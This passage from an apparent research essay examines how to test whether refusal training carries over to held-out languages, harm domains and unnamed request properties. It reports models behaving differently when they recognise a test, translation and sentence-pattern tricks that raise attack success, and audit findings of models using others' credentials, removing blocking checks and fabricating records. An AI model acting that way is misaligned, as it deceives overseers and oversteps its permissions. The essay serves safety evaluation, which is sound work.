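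The held-out requests were also less new to the trained models than the languages they were written in. The same language model, Gemma 4, translated the templates and filled the gaps in all 60 languages, so its writing style may have helped the trained models recognise harmful requests.

### What a rotation would add

Neuwinger and colleagues compare seen languages with held-out ones, but the two sets differed before training, when Olmo's attack success was 24.3% in the seen languages and 15.1% in the held-out ones. The gap after training therefore mixes the effect of leaving a language out with differences between the languages themselves. Rotating which languages are held out would let the evaluator compare scores for the same language with and without it in training. An all-groups model, trained on all 60 languages, would allow the same comparison for the 16 held-out languages with much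 less compute.

Rotating the held-out language would also show whether refusal carries over to other languages, such as Thai or Korean, when they are missing from training, which this study can't show. Holding out 43 languages one at a time would take 43 runs per model, and many of those folds would be as easy as Bosnian. Holding out whole branches, such as all ten Slavic languages, would take fewer runs and give a harder test.

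*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 12 languages, comes closer to a rotation. It describes separate training runs on all 12 languages, on six widely used ones, on English alone and on everything except English, plus 11 runs on a single language each. The run without English is a true leave-one-group-out fold, but English is probably the language in which the starting model was already strongest. The runs also differ in the amount of data, from 2,889 examples for English alone to 34,668 for all 12 languages. The single-language runs started from a Llama model whose ability to refuse had been largely removed, which makes the effect of the new training easier to see.

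Neuwinger and colleagues cite that work as evidence that English-only refusal training transfers unevenly to other languages. English-only training can also weaken refusal in other languages, since models that learn to comply with harmful requests in English may then comply with them in Chinese.

### Gaps in models without this training

Most research on language and refusal tests finished models, and in the following comparisons nobody held a language out of training.

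Translating harmful requests from English can raise or lower attack success, depending on the model. On HarmBench, Neuwinger and colleagues found that translation raised it from 0% to 13.7% for Olmo-3.1-32B but lowered it from 13.0% to 5.3% for Llama-3.3-70B.

Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, found a much larger difference in refusal rates between English and Somali. He sent four small open models 100 harmful requests in both languages. A native speaker had verified the translations. Every model also received an English system prompt telling it to be helpful, harmless and honest. In a separate test, the models answered 50 harmless Somali requests.

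| Model | Refusal rate, English | Refusal rate, Somali | Somali answers that complied | Unclear Somali answers | On-topic answers to harmless Somali requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.00) | 0.60 (0.50 to 0.70) | 10 | 30 | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.96 (0.92 to 0.99) | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.34) | 4 | 71 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.00) | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.12) | 12 | 81 | 6% |
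| Aya-23-8B | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.90) | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.10) | 4 | 91 | 22% |

The difference in refusal rate between English and Somali was 0.40 for Gemma (0.31 to 0.50) and 0.93 for Llama (0.88 to 0.98). But in Somali, Llama mostly replaced its refusals with answers that were incoherent, off-topic or in another language, not with harmful help. Its answers to harmless Somali requests were little better, so its low refusal rate probably reflects poor Somali more than weak safety training.

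Across the four models, 30 Somali answers complied with the harmful request. Only nine of these were coherent passages mainly in Somali, and all nine came from Gemma. Gemma was therefore the model most able to give a usable harmful answer in Somali, although it also refused most often in that language.

Aya refused 5% of the harmful Somali requests and 34% of the harmless ones, which would give it a refusal score of about −0.29. The figure is rough because the two sets of requests were not matched, but it suggests that Aya's refusals in Somali depended little on whether the request was harmful.

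### A ratio to English refusal

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in four West African languages, with 14 harmful requests per language. He defines the loss of refusal in language L as

1 − (refusal rate in L ÷ refusal rate in English).

A value of 0 means that the model refuses as often as in English, and 1 means that it never refuses. The published values, however, equal the English refusal rate minus the rate in the other language, so they do not follow this formula.

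| Language | Refusal rate (English: about 90%) | Published loss | Loss by the stated formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | about 55% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Igbo | about 50% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Hausa | about 40% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Igala | about 35% | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The error does not change the order of the languages, but that order is uncertain. If the model refused 5 of the 14 Igala requests and 8 of the 14 Yoruba ones, the 95% Wilson intervals would overlap, running from 0.16 to 0.61 and from 0.33 to 0.79. The ratio also does not account for over-refusal, which the benchmark cannot measure because it has no safe requests.

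The way Faruna's program detected refusals could explain part of the drop. The program counted any response containing an English phrase such as "i cannot" or "safety guidelines" as a refusal. A refusal written in Yoruba would normally contain none of these phrases, so the program would count it as compliance. The program also treated responses of fewer than 20 words as likely refusals, which would catch some short Yoruba refusals but also miscount short harmful answers. Faruna acknowledges both kinds of error.

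The requests also differed in framing. The English ones were blunt, such as a question about how to kill someone without being caught, while the others were framed as folklore, history or role-play. Faruna argues that writing the requests directly in each language, instead of translating them, separates a failure of safety from a failure of understanding. Writing them directly avoids clumsy translations, but it cannot show that the model understood the request.

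### Four explanations for a low score

A low refusal score in a held-out language has at least four possible explanations, and each needs its own check.

| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The model did not understand the request, or cannot write the language | Ask harmless questions in the language and have a speaker rate the answers |
| The translation changed the request | Translate it back into English and test the model on the result |
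| The judge mislabelled the responses | Have speakers label a sample without seeing the judge's labels |
| Refusal did not carry over | Rule out the other three, then add the language to training and see whether the score rises |

The harmless questions should be about as difficult as the harmful requests, because a model may be able to name the capital of Somalia and still fail to follow a long instruction. The evaluator can also ask the model to summarise each harmful request in English. A correct summary shows that the model understood the request, although some models will refuse to write one. A coherent, relevant harmful answer needs no further check, since a model could hardly produce one without understanding the request.

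Back-translation is most useful when the model is also tested on the original English request. If the model refuses the original but answers the version translated into Hausa and back, the translation probably weakened or obscured the harm. For requests like Faruna's, the evaluator should also translate the folklore or role-play into English, so that only the language differs. A speaker of the language should read the safe requests too, because a word that is harmless in English may have an offensive second meaning in another language.

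Judges need checking in each language, as in any other group. Neuwinger and colleagues compared their judge with Llama Guard on harmful requests. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.53 in English and 0.31 in languages with little training data. With Llama-3.3-70B as the second judge, kappa was 0.59 in English and 0.42 in those languages. These figures do not show which judge was wrong. In Dahir's spot-check, a native speaker agreed with the judge on all 74 responses, but the speaker could see the judge's labels, and most of the responses were easy to classify.

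Counting unclear responses separately helps to distinguish between the explanations. With unclear responses excluded, 86% of Gemma's Somali responses were refusals, compared with 37% of Llama's. Llama's percentage is based on only 19 responses, and some requests may be easier for a model to understand than others, so this rate should be reported alongside the ordinary one, not instead of it.

### Safety pathways shared between languages

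One reason refusal might carry over between languages is that it may rely on some of the same connections inside the model. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) identified, for English and each of nine other languages, neurons (single units in the network) that contributed strongly to refusals but not to ordinary answers. They then linked neurons in neighbouring layers if the two tended to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing one clearly changed the other. They call these connections safety pathways. Some of the pathways in each of the other languages also appeared in English.

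To test whether these pathways mattered, they replaced the neurons' activity with its average on harmless requests. The table gives attack success on a multilingual version of AdvBench, averaged over languages other than English.

| Intervention | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 32.5% |
| Disable the pathways shared with English | 52.7% | 91.7% |
| Disable equally many random pathways | 31.2% | 32.3% |
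| Disable all of the language's safety pathways | 60.3% | 82.7% |

Disabling the shared pathways made both models much less safe, while disabling random ones changed almost nothing. This is good evidence that refusal in other languages depends partly on pathways that English also uses. Oddly, disabling the shared pathways in Qwen did more damage than disabling the full set that contains them. The effect may therefore depend on how the rest of the network reacts as well as on how many pathways are disabled.

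Miao and colleagues also argue that poor understanding cannot explain every failure, because a model may answer a general-knowledge question correctly in a language yet comply with a harmful request in it. In their view, the harmful request does not reliably activate the pathways that lead to refusal. This explanation fits coherent harmful answers, such as Gemma's nine in Somali, better than Llama's incoherent ones. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that internal refusal signals are less consistent in poorly covered languages.

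In the models that Miao and colleagues tested, languages that shared more pathways with English already tended to have lower attack success. If the shared pathways also explain why new refusal training carries over to other languages, held-out languages with little overlap should improve least. To test this, an evaluator could measure the overlap before training and compare it with the held-out scores afterwards. Hausa and Zulu would be natural languages to include because Apertus improved little in them.

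## Differences between groups that evaluators cannot list

Languages are unusually easy to hold out one at a time because they have names and people can usually tell which one a request is in. Many other differences between requests have no name, and some properties are the same in every group an evaluator could collect. Holding out each group in turn does not directly test the effect of either, so evaluators need to be precise about what a good result covers.

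### What a good result covers

Take a finished model whose true refusal scores in the K listed groups are S₁ to S_K. Suppose users send requests from these groups in proportions w₁ to w_K, which add up to 1 and are the same for harmful and safe requests. The score on the whole mixture is Σ wₖSₖ, and

Σ wₖSₖ ≥ Σ wₖ · min Sⱼ = min Sⱼ.

The model's score on any such mixture is therefore at least its worst-group score. If the lowest of six scores is 0.76, the model scores at least 0.76 whether most users ask about fraud or about self-harm.

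The floor is guaranteed only if harmful and safe requests are split among the groups in the same proportions. The earlier model that refuses 90% of weapons requests and 10% of fraud requests, harmful or not, scores 0 in both groups. But if nine in ten harmful requests are about fraud and nine in ten safe ones are about weapons, it refuses 18% of the harmful requests and 82% of the safe ones, so its overall score is −0.64. Whatever the proportions, the overall score is at least the lowest refusal rate on harmful requests in any group minus the highest refusal rate on safe requests in any group.

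Neither floor applies to a rotation, because its K scores come from K different models. Testing the final model on all K groups gives a valid floor, but only for subjects that model was trained on.

A new group also need not be a mixture of the old ones. For example, requests for help with stalking someone don't combine fraud, weapons and drugs, and the model's score on them could be anything from −1 to 1. If unlisted groups supply a share ε of both harmful and safe requests, the floor drops to (1 − ε) · min Sⱼ − ε. With a worst-group score of 0.76 and 10% unlisted requests, the floor is 0.58. This floor is for the average over all users, so it doesn't apply to a person who sends only stalking requests.

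### Inference to the next group

Claims about unlisted groups require an assumption about how those groups relate to the listed ones. The usual assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the groups would not change the joint probability distribution of their scores. Under this assumption, nothing known beforehand makes one group more likely than another to score low.

If the K tested groups and the next one are exchangeable, each of the K + 1 has the same chance of scoring below all the others. Those chances can't add up to more than 1, so the chance that the next group scores below all K tested groups is at most 1/(K + 1). For ten tested groups, this is about 9%. The bound doesn't limit how far below the others the next score could fall.

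A stronger claim puts an upper limit on the share of groups on which the model fails, for example by scoring below 0.60 on refusal. If the model fails on more than 5% of all groups, the chance that it passes on all n groups drawn independently at random is below 0.95ⁿ. This bound first drops below 0.05 at n = 59, where it is 0.0485. An evaluator therefore needs 59 random groups with no failures to claim with 95% confidence that the model fails on at most 5% of groups, or 93 random groups if the model fails on one of them.

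| Groups tested, all passing | Greatest chance that the next scores below them all | Share of failing groups that the result cannot rule out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14% | 39% |
| 10 | 9% | 26% |
| 19 | 5% | 15% |
| 44 | 2% | 7% |
| 59 | 2% | 5% |

With six harm domains, a perfect record is compatible with failure on more than a third of all domains.

These figures hold for one model tested on groups that were all absent from its training. In a rotation, they are approximate and probably slightly conservative, because the final model trains on one more group than each fold's model. Holding out 59 groups at once also takes only one training run per seed, instead of the 59 needed to rotate through them.

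### Lists that somebody wrote

Evaluators list harm domains that somebody has already thought of, usually because they are well known or easy to collect requests for, so the listed domains are not a random sample. Developers read the same lists when they assemble training data, and discussions of these harms are probably common in pretraining text too. The next domain may be unlisted because nobody has seen it yet, which is a good reason to expect a model to score lower on it than on the listed domains.

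The 9% chance applies to a group that turns up at random, but a determined attacker looks for a group on which the model is weak. Suppose that ten listed groups and 20 unlisted ones really are exchangeable, and that an attacker tries all 20 unlisted groups and keeps the one with the lowest score. Ignoring ties, each of the 30 groups is equally likely to have the lowest score overall, so the chance that the attacker's group scores below every listed one is 20 in 30, or two-thirds.

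An evaluator can make the assumption true by drawing groups at random from a large list. If 59 categories drawn at random from Opir's 854 bottom-level categories showed no failures, that would support the claim that at most about 42 of the 854 fail. But for most of the 59, similar categories would remain in the training data, and the claim would cover only harms that the taxonomy's makers had thought of. Languages suit random sampling better because reference works list nearly all of them, although for most languages it would be hard to find speakers to check the requests.

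### A difference inside every group

Suppose that in each of six harm domains, 80% of the harmful requests are plain questions and 20% have an unusual sentence structure. The model refuses 95% of the plain requests and 40% of the unusual ones. Its refusal rate is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84 in every domain, so the worst domain scores the same as the best. But someone who always uses the unusual structure will get an answer 60% of the time. More seeds or more requests would make the evaluator more confident in the 0.84 without revealing this difference.

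Sentence structure is a realistic example. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on facts from Wikipedia. They gave each type of fact its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.92 at completing facts in the familiar pattern and 0.51 in a pattern from another subject area. The largest model's score fell from 0.94 to 0.40. Swapping key words for their opposites hardly lowered the scores as long as the pattern stayed the same, so the models relied more on the pattern than on the meaning.

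The researchers also added text with sentence patterns from unrelated training tasks to 1,000 harmful requests. The refusal rate of a finished OLMo-2 chat model shifted considerably, falling in most versions and rising in some. The added text also made the requests longer and could introduce a second task, so sentence pattern may not explain the whole shift. The study did not cover reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer.

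The problem is easy to fix once someone suspects the right property. The evaluator can use software to label parts of speech, regroup the same requests by sentence pattern, and run the rotation again. This requires no new data, because the difference was already present and the original grouping had averaged it out.

### A property that every fold shares

Regrouping does not help when all the requests share a property. Each fold measures how often a model refuses requests that belong to group k and also have the shared property c, and c stays the same whichever group is held out. The property may be obvious, like the lack of earlier conversation, or something the evaluator can't see, like whatever allows a model to tell that it is being tested.

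Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". A model that has it might refuse harmful requests in a test but answer similar ones from real users. All K scores would then be too high, and the variation between them would not reveal the error.

Recent models often recognise when they are being tested. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), which reports on OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), this ability has grown with each generation of OpenAI's models, and an environment that seems real to one generation may seem artificial to the next. OpenAI's summary, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

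Anthropic's figures are similar in direction. In its automated audits, a judge scored each transcript on whether the model's internal activity showed it treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this recognition makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic found that an earlier model, Mythos 5, did not always state its awareness, so searching a model's written reasoning for mentions of a test would miss some cases.

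### Does recognising a test change refusal?

In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) collected 500 responses from Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, to each of 55 harmful prompts. They sorted the responses by whether the model's reasoning mentioned a test and, if so, by the subject it gave for the test.

| Test mentioned in the reasoning | Responses | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
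| None | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| A test of the model's abilities | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| A test of its safety | 3,008 | 79.8% |
| A test of both | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| A test with no stated purpose | 1,103 | 77.2% |

The overall refusal rate was 44.7%. If the mentions of a test caused the whole difference, the rate without them would be 34.7%, so the test would overstate refusal by ten points. But the table shows only a correlation, and a blatantly harmful prompt could make a model both more suspicious and more likely to refuse. The researchers also chose the 55 prompts that produced the most evaluation awareness, so the effect on an ordinary set of requests could be much smaller.

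In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tested cause and effect. They looked for neurons whose activity changed when a model's reasoning mentioned a test, and fixed 5,000 of them at their average activity in the rest of the reasoning. In their main experiments, this reduced the share of responses that mentioned a test from between 12.6% and 51.8% to at most 1.4%. Refusal also fell in QwQ-32B, another open reasoning model.

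The model's failure to recognise the test may not fully explain why it refused less. Refusal also fell in responses that did not mention a test, and the loss of such mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the drop. Many of the suppressed neurons also pushed the model directly towards refusing. When the researchers preserved that part of the neurons' output and suppressed the rest, about half of the lost refusal came back. An experiment that suppresses evaluation awareness can therefore reduce refusal directly, and so exaggerate how much the model depends on recognising tests.

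The same doubt applies to an Anthropic finding about Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the company's report that inhibiting internal signs of evaluation awareness modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Anthropic concludes that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than its evaluations suggest. It also offers another explanation, that wondering whether it is being tested is part of how the model recognises misuse and would happen with real users too.

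Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae describes a study, published in November 2026, in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI examined whether six models respected warnings during programming tasks. All six did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in comparable real use. Their reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. The models succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the test's purpose, and 22.8% of the time when it misidentified the test as one about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

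The studies of refusal mostly suggest that scores are inflated, but none establishes by how much. The purpose a model infers for a test seems to matter more than whether it detects the test. A model that detects signs of an over-refusal test might even answer more harmful requests than it would in real use.

Training can change recognition, so recognition may raise scores more for one training recipe than for another, making comparisons between them invalid. In Feng and colleagues' study, the final version of OLMo 3, trained by reinforcement learning, mentioned tests much more often than the versions from the two earlier training stages. A refusal recipe built on benchmark-style prompts might similarly teach a model to refuse whatever looks like a benchmark. The held-out score would then rise in every fold, and the evaluator would mistake this for refusal carrying over to new groups.

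Evaluators can check for this in several ways:

- Count how often the reasoning mentions a test before and after refusal training. A large increase is a warning, although no increase proves little.
- Add a line stating that the request is part of a test, and see whether the refusal rates change. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this in one environment that tempts models to cheat on a task. Cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1 barely changed. The result is tentative and does not concern refusal.
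- Put the held-out requests into realistic conversations and compare the scores. A simple classifier, like the one Fomin used to identify datasets, can estimate how easily these conversations can be told apart from real ones.

### Searching the data for weak subgroups

Several methods either look for weaknesses without a prepared list of groups or make the list longer. Most still need the relevant difference to occur somewhere in the data.

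| Method | Does someone have to name the group first? | Does the difference have to be in the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Label more subgroups in advance | Yes | Yes |
| Read the errors, or cluster the requests | No, but someone has to recognise the pattern | Yes |
| Train to protect every subgroup above a given size | No | Yes |
| Multicalibration | No, but a rule has to be able to pick it out | Yes |
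| Open-ended audit | No | No, but an auditor has to produce it |
| Monitoring in use | No | No, but a user has to produce it |

The first two rows come from medicine. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes classes that contain unrecognised subsets on which a model does much worse. In one case, a radiologist labelled X-rays of hip fractures by type. The model detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. Such labelling is laborious and finds only the subsets the expert thinks of.

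The researchers also examined a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. A radiologist who read its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert as treatment. The model's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. It did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger, but its overall AUC was still 0.87 because 80% of the cases had drains.

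The researchers then tried to find such subsets automatically by clustering the images on the model's internal features and comparing clusters with high and low error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the pneumothorax images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, so the method largely reproduced the radiologist's finding. On a second dataset, of bones and joints, the clusters hardly separated the subsets that the researchers already knew about.

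An evaluator of refusal can do the same with harmful requests that a model answered and safe ones that it refused. Reading a hundred of them probably takes the least effort of any method in the table, and might well reveal a weakness tied to sentence structure. Clustering scales better, but as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains, training pushes networks to ignore variation irrelevant to their task, so their features may not separate the examples by the property that causes the errors. Existing records don't solve this either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always match the information that developers have on file.

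Evaluators who search through many subgroups will also find some that look weak by chance. If the true refusal rate is 0.90 in each of 100 subgroups, and each subgroup contains 50 harmful requests, the lowest observed rate will average about 0.78. Evaluators therefore need to retest a subgroup that looks weak on fresh requests, just as they would retest a group with a low score.

### Protection without group labels

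A training method can protect subgroups that nobody has identified by minimising the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest losses, rather than over all examples. That average is an upper bound on the average loss of any subgroup containing at least a fraction α of the examples. Group DRO, by contrast, needs a group label on every training example.

The ceiling is weaker for small subgroups. If losses are non-negative, a subgroup whose share β is smaller than α can have an average loss of up to (α/β) · C. For a 2% subgroup with α at 10%, that is five times C. The ceiling does not apply to subgroups missing from the data.

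The method also concentrates training on the examples that are hardest for the model, including mislabelled ones. In the reviewed part of SORRY-Bench, every request is labelled harmful, but about 8% are not. If a training set had the same error rate and α were 10%, mislabelled requests could make up most of the 10% that training concentrates on. The model would then learn to refuse safe requests.

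The same reasoning gives a modest guarantee for a finished model. If the model handles 2% of all requests wrongly, then any subgroup that makes up at least 10% of requests has an error rate of at most 20%, even if all the errors fall inside it. If the overall error rate is 10%, the model could be wrong about every request in a subgroup that makes up 10% of requests.

Multicalibration applies to classifiers that estimate a probability, such as one that screens requests before the model answers. Ordinary calibration means that, for example, about 30% of the requests given a 30% probability of being harmful are harmful. Multicalibration requires the same within every subgroup that a large set of rules can define, such as all short combinations of conditions on a request's length, format and vocabulary, so nobody has to name the subgroups one by one.

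Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 requests a 0.30 probability of being harmful, and 300 of them are harmful. Of the 200 requests with a long background text, 120 are harmful (60%). Of the other 800, 180 are harmful (22.5%). The classifier looks well calibrated overall but badly underestimates the risk of requests with a long background text. A multicalibration algorithm would find this subgroup, raise its probability to about 0.60, lower that of the other requests to about 0.23, and continue until no rule picked out a subgroup with a large discrepancy. A filter that blocks requests above 0.50 would then block 120 of the 300 harmful requests, along with 80 safe ones.

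As those 80 requests show, a calibrated estimate can still be too coarse to tell harmful requests from safe ones within a subgroup. The algorithm also needs enough labelled examples in each subgroup, and it can't correct for a property that its rules don't capture or that never varies in the data. If every example comes from a benchmark, multicalibration can't be used to measure how the classifier performs on real conversations.

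### Audits and monitoring

An open-ended audit can test requests outside the existing data because the auditor writes new ones. Infobae reports that OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. The agents found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user. These are not failures of refusal, but an auditor could look for gaps in refusal in the same way, for example by trying unfamiliar subjects and formats until the model complies.

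A failure found in an audit proves that a weakness exists, but an audit may find nothing because it was too short. According to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, OpenAI acknowledges that the results depend on the auditors' access and resources and do not show how often a problem occurs in real use. Audits also share the problem of recognition, as the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 shows.

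Monitoring real use largely avoids artificial test conditions, although some models still mention tests in real conversations. It can also reveal kinds of request that no auditor imagined. But it finds failures only after the model has answered real users, and somebody has to decide which unlabelled requests were harmful. A developer has to review about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations at least once, and twice as many if the judge misses half of the failures. Reading users' conversations also reduces their privacy.

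A compromise is to simulate real use before release. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that models suspect a test about as often in OpenAI's simulated deployments as in real use, unlike in traditional evaluations. In 8 of 11 cases where the frequency of a type of misbehaviour had changed by at least half, the simulations predicted the new rate better than the previous model's rate did. Infobae adds that models may still notice inconsistencies when a simulation invents tool responses. Simulations based on past conversations also contain few new kinds of request.

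### Why an incomplete list still helps

Rotating through the groups takes a lot of compute and still misses unnamed and shared properties, but the usual alternative, a random split, misses them too. Sentence patterns also average out in a random split, and its test requests look just as much like a test. In addition, a random split leaves every listed group in the training data, so it cannot reveal a failure on any of them. In Fomin's study, the differences between the four language models appeared only when whole datasets were missing from training.

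Leave-one-group-out evaluation, unlike a random split, can test the claim that a recipe's refusals carry over to every new group. One low score refutes the claim if it is confirmed on fresh requests with a reliable judge. Six high scores cannot prove the claim, but they rule out six specific ways it could have been false.

The reply depends on evaluators describing the result accurately. A developer may monitor a model closely if they know it was tested only on a random split, but may not if they read that it "generalises to unseen harms". A random split is still better for estimating performance on familiar kinds of request, because it tests models trained on nearly the same mixture as the final one. To test refusal of unfamiliar requests, an evaluator with the budget for a few more folds should probably regroup the requests by a property that nobody has examined yet, such as sentence structure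 or conversation length, before adding a seventh harm domain to the existing six.
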